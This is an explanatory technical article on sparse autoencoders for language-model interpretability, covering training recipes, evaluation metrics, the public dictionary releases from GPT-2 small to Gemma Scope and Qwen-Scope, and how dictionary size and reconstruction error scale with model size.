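# How sparse autoencoder features change from GPT-2 to larger open models

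## Sparse autoencoders and the language models compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a short list of active "features", drawn from a dictionary that can hold thousands or millions of them. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as legal language or the word "the", so researchers use SAEs to study what a model represents as it processes text. The method took shape around 2023 on very small models. Research groups have since applied it to models hundreds of times larger and found features that differ in many ways from the earlier ones. These differences are hard to explain because the large models differ from the small ones in much more than size.

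### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind all the models compared here, a layer usually has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Any vector the network computes along the way is called an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as reading from and adding to one running vector per token, the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It is the usual input to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and in GPT-2 small it has 768 numbers.

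There is little reason to expect each of the 768 numbers in the residual stream to have its own meaning. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers' weights to match, and get a model with the same behaviour but entirely different numbers. There is more reason to expect this of neurons inside the MLP, since a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but they often mix unrelated meanings just as much. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

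The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can give each feature its own direction, with some interference between them. The interference stays low when features are rare, because few of them are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in tiny artificial networks by making the input features sparser, but they thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Superposition in language models is still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one, and the case for SAEs relies on it.

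### How an SAE works

If features are directions, and few are active on any token, then one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this with an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation x, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from the result:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

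Here f has one number per feature, most of them zero. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, b and b_enc are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets some of the encoder's outputs to zero. (Some recipes leave out the subtraction of b in the encoder. Nothing is lost, since b_enc can absorb it.) Training adjusts all of these to minimise a loss, typically over billions of activations:

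$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) grows as f becomes less sparse, and λ sets its weight. For a fixed dictionary size, fewer active features generally mean a worse reconstruction, so the two terms conflict.

A three-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Take a dictionary of four features with directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1) and d₄ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Let the activation be x = (7, 4.1, 4.9) and the offset b = (1, 1, 1), so that x − b = (6, 3.1, 3.9). Suppose too that b_enc is zero and that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, an arrangement that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, adopted for their SAEs. Multiplying x − b by each direction gives 6, 3.1, 3.9 and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98. Keep the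 two largest values, for features 1 and 4, and set the others to zero. The decoder then returns

$$\hat{x} = 6\,d_1 + 4.98\,d_4 + b = (7,\ 3.988,\ 4.984)$$

with a squared error of 0.0196. If feature 1 stood for French and feature 4 for legal language, one could read this activation as French legal text.

If all four features stayed active, the same decoder would return (7, 7.088, 8.884). This is badly wrong because features 2 and 3 overlap with feature 4, so the sum counts the same content twice. The result therefore depends heavily on how an SAE selects its active features, which is the main difference between the training recipes.

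### The training recipes

The early SAEs of Bricken and of Cunningham used the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, where S(f) is the sum of the feature values. This method is known to shrink features that should stay active. In the example, a ReLU encoder needs an offset of about −4 to set features 2 and 3 to zero, and the same offset cuts feature 1 from 6 to 2 and feature 4 from 4.98 to 0.98. The L1 penalty further reduces every active value. It also requires a constraint on the length of the feature directions, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving the feature values and doubling the directions, without making anything sparser.

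Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, as in the worked example. This lets the experimenter set the number of active features directly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. In the example, a threshold of 4 would zero features 2 and 3 and keep the values 6 and 4.98. JumpReLU's penalty counts active features rather than summing their values. Because a count changes in jumps, its gradient gives no information about where to set the thresholds, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate a usable gradient from the encoder values in a narrow window around each threshold.

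BatchTopK relaxes TopK by keeping the B × k largest values across a batch of B tokens, so some tokens get more than k features and others fewer. After training, it uses a single fixed threshold, so the result for one token no longer depends on the others in the batch. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80. They also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better and disturbed the model's predictions less at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it still reconstructed activations better, but it disturbed predictions less only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. The ranking of sparse autoencoder methods can therefore change with the language model, so rankings from GPT-2 need to be checked on other models.

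Matryoshka training addresses a different problem, the loss of broad features as the dictionary grows. In feature splitting, an SAE reduces the number of active features by replacing a broad feature such as "punctuation mark" with separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but stops firing in some cases. For example, a feature for female names fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature fires instead. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) require the first m₁ features to rebuild the activation on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary, and they add up the errors. The early features tend to stay general because they have to work without the later, more specialised ones. Reconstruction is somewhat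 worse at the same sparsity.

### Measuring a dictionary and its features

The width of a dictionary is the number of features in it, and L0 is the average number active on a token. In the worked example, the width is four and the L0 is two. A low L0 keeps descriptions short, but it can also damage the features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries with too low an L0 performed poorly at sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept. BatchTopK and JumpReLU behaved similarly at low L0 and diverged at high L0. Comparing two language models at the same fixed L0 could therefore be unfair to one of them.

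Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error summed over many tokens, divided by the squared error from always guessing the mean activation. An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, while one is no better than guessing the mean. FVU values from different models may not be comparable, because they depend on which tokens are counted and on any rescaling of the activations beforehand. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) documents that the public releases differ on both.

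FVU counts all variance equally, whether or not the model uses it. Another test replaces x with the reconstruction x̂ while the language model runs, and measures how much worse its next-token predictions become. Loss recovered puts this on a scale where 100 per cent means no harm and zero means as much harm as replacing the activation with zeros. This baseline is far too easy for the residual stream, because zeroing it destroys the model's predictions, so a high loss recovered on its own is weak evidence of a good SAE. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million features, scored 98.2 per cent, but with its reconstruction in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

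Some features permanently stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90 per cent of a dictionary's features died without countermeasures, compared with 7 per cent in the 16-million-feature dictionary trained with them. Nominal width can therefore overstate how many working features a dictionary has.

Researchers interpret a feature by first looking at the text on which it fires. For large dictionaries, they have a language model write a short description from examples. In the method Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model then predicts from the description alone where the feature fires on other text, and the description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. The first five features in one of their Pythia dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. A description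 can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" still earns a high score.

Two interventions test what a feature does. Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the activation. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes, this mainly made a following "s" less likely. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, x + αd, to push the output towards the concept. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) steered a Qwen3 model with a feature for classical Chinese, and the model's continuation of a modern story shifted into a classical style. That is a single case study, but ablation and steering give causal evidence that describing when a feature fires cannot.

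### The language models

Most of the evidence comes from seven families of models. The table lists the members of each family in order of size, separated by slashes. The tokenizer column gives the vocabulary size, which is the number of distinct tokens. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the residual stream, whereas rotary encoding encodes position only inside attention. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector and rescales it before a layer uses it, while RMSNorm only rescales it.

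| Model | Parameters | Residual width | Layers | Training text | Tokenizer (vocabulary) | Position encoding | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 768 | 12 | WebText: pages linked from Reddit, about 40 GB | byte-level BPE, 50,257 | learned, absolute | LayerNorm |
| Pythia | 70M / 160M / 410M | 512 / 768 / 1,024 | 6 / 12 / 24 | The Pile, about 300 billion tokens | BPE, about 50,000 | rotary | LayerNorm |
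| Gemma 2 | 2B / 9B / 27B | 2,304 / 3,584 / 4,608 | 26 / 42 / 46 | mainly English web text, code and science; 2 / 8 / 13 trillion tokens | SentencePiece, about 256,000 | rotary | RMSNorm, before and after each sublayer |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 4,096 | 32 | web text, code and several languages; about 15 trillion tokens | BPE, about 128,000 | rotary | RMSNorm |
| Gemma 3 | 270M / 1B / 4B / 12B / 27B | 640 / 1,152 / 2,560 / 3,840 / 5,376 | 18 / 26 / 34 / 48 / 62 | multilingual, with images from 4B up; 2 to 14 trillion tokens | SentencePiece, about 262,000 | rotary | RMSNorm, before and after each sublayer |
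| Qwen3 | 1.7B / 8B / 30B (3B active) | 2,048 / 4,096 / 2,048 | 28 / 36 / 48 | 119 languages, about 36 trillion tokens | byte-level BPE, about 152,000 | rotary | RMSNorm |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B / 9B / 27B / 35B (3B active) | 2,048 / 4,096 / 5,120 / 2,048 | 24 / 32 / 64 / 40 | multilingual, amount undisclosed | byte-level BPE, about 250,000 | rotary, in the full-attention layers | RMSNorm |

Every column differs between GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B, so comparing these two models alone can't show which differences in features come from size. If a feature for a programming error appears in Gemma but not in GPT-2, the reason may be Gemma's larger capacity, but Gemma was also trained on far more code, has a vocabulary five times as large, and handles position and normalisation differently.

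A few comparisons hold some of the table's columns constant. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same width and number of layers, so size can hardly explain a difference between their features. The three Pythia models share their training text and tokenizer, which makes them the best-controlled test of size in the table, but the largest has only 410 million parameters. The Gemma 2 models are much larger but less well controlled, because the 9B model was trained on four times as much text as the 2B model. Size is also ambiguous. Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about a tenth of its parameters on any token, and its residual stream is the same width as that of Qwen3-1.7B.

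The autoencoders differ as well as the language models. Released SAEs vary in training recipe and, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, in the text that supplied the activations. Training new SAEs with one recipe on several models removes much of this variation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to this, using the same four recipes and a default budget of 500 million tokens on Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. However, the context length was 1,024 tokens for the first two models and 2,048 for Qwen3-8B. The only dictionary width common to all three, 65,536 features, is 85 times the width of the residual stream in Pythia-160M but only 16 times that in Qwen3-8B. An experimenter therefore has to choose between keeping the dictionary width equal across models and keeping its ratio to the residual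 stream width equal.

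## The public releases, from GPT-2 small to Qwen-Scope

Training dictionaries for every layer of a language model is expensive, so comparisons between models often rely on SAEs that somebody else has published. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations to cover the Gemma 2 models. Whoever publishes a set also chooses its layers, widths, sparsity and training text. These choices changed a good deal between 2023 and 2026, as researchers moved to larger language models. (Release names use K for 1,024, so a 16K dictionary has 16,384 features.)

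### The early dictionaries for Pythia and GPT-2 small

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their dictionaries had 0.5 to 8 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 256 to 4,096 for Pythia-70M. They trained on 5 to 50 million activations from The Pile, and a run took less than an hour on one graphics card. They had less success with the MLPs. In an MLP dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to interpret.

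Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M share their training text and tokenizer, so comparing them could have isolated the effect of model size. However, the published experiments differ in more than model size. Cunningham and colleagues ran their main causal experiment on Pythia-410M with dictionaries trained on about 7 million activations, but compared dictionary sizes on Pythia-70M with 20 million activations.

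In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) needed wider coverage to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each dictionary had 32,768 features, or 64 per residual dimension. With these SAEs, fewer than 100 components explained most of the model's performance at matching verbs to their subjects, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The comparison somewhat overstates the SAEs' advantage, because some of the components were error terms, which contain everything the SAE failed to reconstruct at a given site. These errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

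In February 2024, Bloom released 12 dictionaries for GPT-2 small, one per layer (*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*). Each has 32 × 768 = 24,576 features and was trained with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text. The L0 rises from 12 in layer 0 to 71 in layer 9, then falls to 50–60 in the last two layers.

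The training recipe would produce some of the rise in features per token across GPT-2's layers even if the model didn't use more features in later layers. Bloom used the same L1 penalty weight in every layer, but activations grow with depth, so training pushes less hard for sparsity in later layers. If all activations double in length, the squared error grows fourfold while the L1 penalty only doubles, which halves the penalty's weight relative to the error.

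The release also had a bug in its handling of dead features. Bloom used "ghost gradients", an extra loss term that pushes dead features towards the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The method should pass a dead feature's encoder output through an exponential, which has a nonzero slope everywhere. But Bloom's code applied a ReLU first, which turned the dead feature's negative encoder output into a constant zero, so no gradient reached the encoder.

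The dictionaries nevertheless had few dead features, with between 14 and 20 per cent in the first four layers and none from layer 6 on. After further tests, Bloom attributed this largely to their smaller size, since earlier attempts had used about 50,000 features. The episode shows how easy it is to credit the wrong part of a training method for a good result, though it doesn't invalidate the dictionaries.

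*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a second GPT-2 series with the same penalty weight, learning rate and amount of OpenWebText, split into sequences of at most 128 tokens. The series has eight dictionaries, all on layer 8, with widths that double from 768 to 98,304 features. Their L0 stays between 35 and 44, so the series isolates dictionary width unusually well. Because the sequences are short, no feature in these dictionaries could learn to respond to something more than 128 tokens back.

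OpenAI published TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 small in June 2024, alongside the work of Gao and colleagues. They include dictionaries of 32K and 128K features for the attention outputs. Readers can browse these on the *GPT2-Small* page of Neuronpedia, a website that shows SAE features and the text on which they fire. To keep features alive, Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that trains the most strongly responding dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. For GPT-2 small, this loss uses 512 dead features at a time and has a weight of 1/32.

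### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI trained dictionaries on much larger models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but both models are proprietary, so outsiders could not run the dictionaries on them. Gemma Scope was the first release to cover every layer of open models with several billion parameters. It has JumpReLU SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but covers only the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model. It also includes a few dictionaries for the instruction-tuned 9B model, the version trained to answer users.

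The widths run from 16K to 1M. Lieberum and colleagues trained the 16K dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, the 1M ones on 16 billion and all others on 8 billion. They released several SAEs with different L0 values for each layer, site and width, for a total of more than 2,000. They trained the SAEs for the base models on text from the same distribution as the training text of Gemma 1, the previous generation.

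Features from "attention output" sites can describe different vectors. In Gemma Scope, the term means the combined outputs of the attention heads before the layer's final matrix multiplication. Marks and colleagues used the vector after that multiplication, which is what the layer adds to the residual stream.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. It has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths. One of the four "sites" is a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. The widths are 32K and 128K, or 8 and 32 features per residual dimension, and the L0 is about 50. The training text was SlimPajama, a public mixture of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, with each document truncated to 1,024 tokens.

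Llama Scope trains TopK SAEs, but starts with 4,096 active features per token, as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and lowers the number to k over the first tenth of training. After training, it replaces the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, which turns each SAE into a JumpReLU SAE. Dead features were so rare that it used no auxiliary loss. Llama Scope covers only one language model, so seeing the effect of model size requires comparing it with another release.

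### Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen dictionaries

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025) covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. It includes JumpReLU SAEs with 16K and 256K features at three sites in every layer. At four depths (25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model), it adds more widths, up to 1M features for the residual stream. All five model sizes use the same set of widths and target L0 values.

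McDougall and colleagues also changed how they trained the SAEs. The penalty in the first Gemma Scope grows in proportion to the number of active features, so the same penalty weight can lead to different L0 values in different models. The new penalty grows with the square of the distance between the L0 and a chosen target, which pulls every dictionary towards the same L0. They added a second penalty on features that fire too often, which in its strongest form removed all features active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They also used Matryoshka training. A difference between a Gemma 2 and a Gemma 3 dictionary may therefore come from the SAE rather than the language model.

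McDougall and colleagues started each chat dictionary from the finished base dictionary and trained it further on the chat model's own answers to user prompts. This makes matching features easy to find, but it also biases the dictionaries toward similarity, because further training changes a feature little if it still works. The share of features common to a base and a chat dictionary is therefore weak evidence about how much chat training changed the model.

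*Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, covers the residual stream of all layers in seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, two of them mixture-of-experts models. The Qwen Team used TopK, Gao's auxiliary loss with the same weight of 1/32, and text from its own pretraining data. The dictionaries for the ordinary models have 16 features per residual dimension and come in versions with k = 50 and k = 100. For the mixture-of-experts models, the team released a 32K dictionary with k = 50 and a 128K one with k = 100. Because width and sparsity change together, a difference between these two dictionaries could come from either. The dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest ordinary model, come from the instruction-tuned version, while all the others come from base models.

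The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, from June 2026, fill part of this gap. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes JumpReLU dictionaries for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, with the weights to follow within months. The dictionaries cover every layer of the two smaller models at three sites, but only nine early layers of the 8B model's residual stream. They were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, so they describe how a chat model processes web pages, whereas the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 were trained on conversations.

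### Why the releases rarely isolate model size

The table sets the releases side by side. R stands for the residual stream, A for attention output and M for MLP output.

| Published by | Language models | Layers and sites | Width | Recipe and L0 | Text and training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 410M | mainly R, some M | 0.5 to 8 × residual width | ReLU with L1 | The Pile, 5 to 50 million |
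| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | all; R, A, M | 32K | ReLU with L1 | – |
| Bloom | GPT-2 small | all; R | 24K | ReLU with L1; 12 to 71 | OpenWebText, 300 million |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* | GPT-2 small | layer 8; R | 768 to 96K | sparsity penalty; 35 to 44 | OpenWebText, 300 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | includes A | 32K, 128K | TopK | – |
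| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | all; R, A, M | 16K and 64K (2B), 16K and 128K (9B); up to 1M in some layers | JumpReLU; several per site | Gemma 1 text, 4 to 16 billion |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | three; R | 128K | JumpReLU; several per site | Gemma 1 text, 8 billion |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | all; R, A, M, transcoders | 32K, 128K | TopK, then JumpReLU; about 50 | SlimPajama |
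| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M to 27B, base and chat | all; R, A, M, transcoders | 16K, 256K; up to 1M in four layers | JumpReLU; targets from 10 to 150 | Gemma 3 text; chat answers |
| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | all; R | 32K to 128K | TopK; 50 or 100 | Qwen pretraining text |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B, 8B, instruction-tuned | all R, A, M (1.7B, 4B); nine R (8B) | 16K, 64K | JumpReLU; 80 or 160 | FineWeb-Edu, 5 / 7 / 9 billion |

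The dictionaries are easier to compare by features per residual dimension and training tokens per feature. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries have 24,576 / 768 = 32 features per dimension and 300 million / 24,576 ≈ 12,200 tokens per feature. The 16K dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 / 2,304 ≈ 7.1 features per dimension and 4 billion / 16,384 ≈ 244,000 tokens per feature. The 64K dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B have 65,536 / 2,048 = 32 features per dimension and 5 billion / 65,536 ≈ 76,300 tokens per feature.

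The GPT-2 and Qwen3 dictionaries therefore match exactly on the first ratio and differ sixfold on the second. The difference matters most for rare concepts. A concept that appears once in a million tokens occurs about 300 times in Bloom's training data, 4,000 times in the Gemma data and 5,000 times in the Qwen3 data. If the Qwen3 dictionary has a feature for it and the GPT-2 dictionary doesn't, GPT-2 may still represent the concept, because its SAE may have been trained on too few examples to learn the feature.

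The same problem affects almost every pair in the table. For example, Bloom's dictionaries and the 16K ones for Gemma 2 9B differ in activation function, penalty, training text and number of training tokens, as well as in language model. The Gemma dictionaries were trained on 13 times as many tokens. Llama Scope's 128K dictionaries have the same ratio of 32 features per dimension as Bloom's, but they differ in recipe, text and the rule for stopping features from dying.

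Averaging over many releases wouldn't remove these differences, because SAE recipe and model size are confounded. Recipes improved during the same years that researchers turned to larger models, and few people went back to GPT-2 with the newer methods. Neuronpedia lists six sets of GPT-2 small dictionaries from December 2023 to July 2024 and then nothing new until 2026. As a result, public SAEs for small models usually use an early recipe and little training data, while those for large models use a later recipe and a lot of data.

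The scores that accompany the releases don't solve this, partly because their definitions vary. Lieberum and colleagues report the usual FVU, but He and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, which includes the mean. Suppose the mean vector has a squared length of 3, the variance around it is 1 and the squared error is 0.2. For the same reconstruction, the first definition gives 0.2 / 1, or 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the second gives 0.2 / (3 + 1), or 5 per cent.

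### The pairs that come closest

Gemma 2 2B and 9B are the best-documented pair. Both have 16K dictionaries at every layer and site, trained with the same recipe on the same text for the same number of tokens, and one can choose SAEs with similar L0 values. Both also have residual-stream dictionaries at all seven widths from 16K to 1M exactly halfway through the model, after 13 of 26 layers in 2B and 21 of 42 in 9B. But a 16K dictionary has 7.1 features per dimension in the 2B model and only 4.6 in the 9B model. The other set that covers all layers has a width of 64K for the 2B model and 128K for the 9B model. The 9B model was also trained on four times as much text, and choosing different SAEs cannot correct for that.

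The ratios do match for Gemma 2 2B and 27B. The larger model's residual stream is twice as wide, so a 64K dictionary for the 2B model and a 128K one for the 27B model both have 28.4 features per dimension. Lieberum and colleagues trained both on 8 billion tokens, so the larger dictionary got half as many tokens per feature. The two can be compared only at the three layers that the 27B release covers.

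The five Gemma 3 models form a longer series, with one recipe, one set of dictionary widths and matched depths. At a fixed width, larger models have far fewer features per residual-stream dimension. A 16K dictionary has 25.6 features per dimension in the 270M model but 3.0 in the 27B model, so a trend across the series could be a trend in relative dictionary size. Comparing the 270M and 4B models can test this, because the 4B model's residual stream is exactly four times as wide. At the four selected depths, a 64K dictionary for the 270M model and a 256K dictionary for the 4B model both have 102.4 features per dimension. If a difference appears both at equal width and at equal ratio, dictionary size is unlikely to explain it. Training data still might, since the Gemma 3 models were trained on different amounts of text and only those from 4B up were also trained on images.

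Qwen-Scope adds two useful pairs. Qwen3-1.7B and 8B have the same ratio of 16, the same k and full coverage of the residual stream. Qwen3-1.7B and the 30B mixture-of-experts model match even more closely, as both have 2,048 residual dimensions and a 32K dictionary with k = 50. The SAE shape stays constant in this second pair while the number of parameters grows more than seventeenfold. But the larger model also replaces the ordinary MLP with a set of experts, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

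These releases include no larger GPT-2 model, but GPT-2 small is useful for comparing methods because researchers have applied so many to it. Besides Bloom's and OpenAI's dictionaries, Neuronpedia hosts a set from Apollo Research trained end to end, a method that favours features that matter for the model's predictions over those that only help rebuild activations. The differences between these sets give a rough measure of how much the training method alone can change the features. A difference between GPT-2 and Gemma features should be larger than that before anyone attributes it to the language model. The collection is still growing, with a set called ICA Lens, by Liu, Han and others, dated 2026. Its name suggests independent component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, so it may offer a comparison with a method other than sparse autoencoders.

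## How dictionary size and reconstruction error grow with the model

Knowing how wide a dictionary each language model needs would make it easier to compare two models fairly. Gao and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They trained TopK dictionaries of many widths on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, and examined how reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows.

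### Error as a function of width and sparsity

For GPT-4, they fitted a single formula to the error L of dictionaries with n features, k of them active on each token. They trained each dictionary until its error stopped improving, so the formula describes the best their recipe can do at a given n and k:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

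Here L is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

At k = 32, the formula becomes 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199. The first term is a power law in the width n, so each doubling of the width reduces it by 11 per cent. The 0.199 doesn't depend on n, so widening would not reduce it. The table gives the errors the formula predicts for three widths.

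| k | Formula | 32,768 features | 1.05 million | 16.8 million | Unlimited width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 2.14 n^(−0.221) + 0.177 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Error falls slowly as the dictionary widens. Halving the part of the error that depends on n takes about 70 times as many features at k = 32 and about 23 times as many at k = 128. The exponent grows in magnitude with k because γ is negative. Gao and colleagues say the formula holds only when k is small compared with the width of the residual stream, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that width.

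They had been unsure whether to expect any error that widening can't remove, but including it made their curves fit much better. One explanation they offer is that activations contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress. In that case, perfect reconstruction would be the wrong target. Still, the figure of 0.18 or 0.20 comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond any dictionary anyone has trained.

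Widening the dictionary also helps less and less on GPT-2 small. In the eight dictionaries from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the squared error falls from 2.72 at 768 features to 1.14 at 98,304. The first doubling of width cuts the error by 18 per cent and the last by 5 per cent. This could be the same kind of floor, but each dictionary was trained on 300 million tokens, which is about 390,000 tokens per feature for the narrowest and 3,000 for the widest, so the widest ones may need more training.

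*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides a rough check on the exponents. It applies SAEs to embeddings, vectors that summarise whole texts, and finds exponents from 0.12 to 0.18 that also rise with k. Gao's formula gives 0.13 at k = 16 and 0.19 at k = 64. Gao and colleagues also found that, at an L0 of 128, error falls faster with width for TopK than for the older ReLU training recipe, so the advantage of TopK dictionaries over the early GPT-2 ones grows with width.

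### What a larger language model needs

Gao and colleagues held k at 32 and varied the size of the language model within the GPT-4 series. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their reconstruction error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

When reconstruction error falls more slowly with dictionary width, the same improvement takes many more features. For illustration, if the exponent is 0.20 for a small model and 0.15 for a large one, halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.20) = 32 times as many features for the small model and 2^(1/0.15) ≈ 100 times for the large one. Keeping the same number of features per residual dimension would not make up for this, because the gap in required features widens as the target error falls.

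This experiment isolates model size far better than any comparison between GPT-2 and Gemma. Its result is consistent with larger models having more features but doesn't establish it, because reconstruction error could rise with model size for several reasons. A larger model may represent more concepts, it may use more of them at once, so that a fixed k of 32 would leave more of them out, or its activations may contain more of the structure that SAEs handle badly.

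Wider dictionaries also need more training data. The number of tokens needed for the error to settle grew with dictionary width n, roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. A dictionary 1,000 times as wide would therefore need about 63 times as many tokens for GPT-2 small and 89 times as many for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue forever, because the amount of training per feature would shrink towards zero.

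### The Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries

In May 2024, when most published SAEs were still trained on small models, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model, using ReLU and an L1 penalty. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and each dictionary explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, an FVU of at most 0.35.

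The share of dead features rose with width, from 2 per cent in the 1M dictionary to 35 per cent in the 4M one and 65 per cent in the 34M one. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million working features. The widest dictionary is nominally 32 times as wide as the narrowest but has only about 11 times as many working features.

OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary followed in June. Gao and colleagues trained its 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7 per cent of the features were dead, which left about 15 million working features, more than in Anthropic's dictionary of twice the nominal width. Gao and colleagues credited the low share of dead features to their auxiliary loss and to starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder. They warned that many of the features' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond to a single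 clear meaning.

Both teams count a feature as dead if it doesn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, so they can mistake very rare features for dead ones. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens on average has about a 90 per cent chance of not firing in that sample. Some of the "dead" features in the 34M dictionary could therefore be working features that rarely fire, although Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead features.

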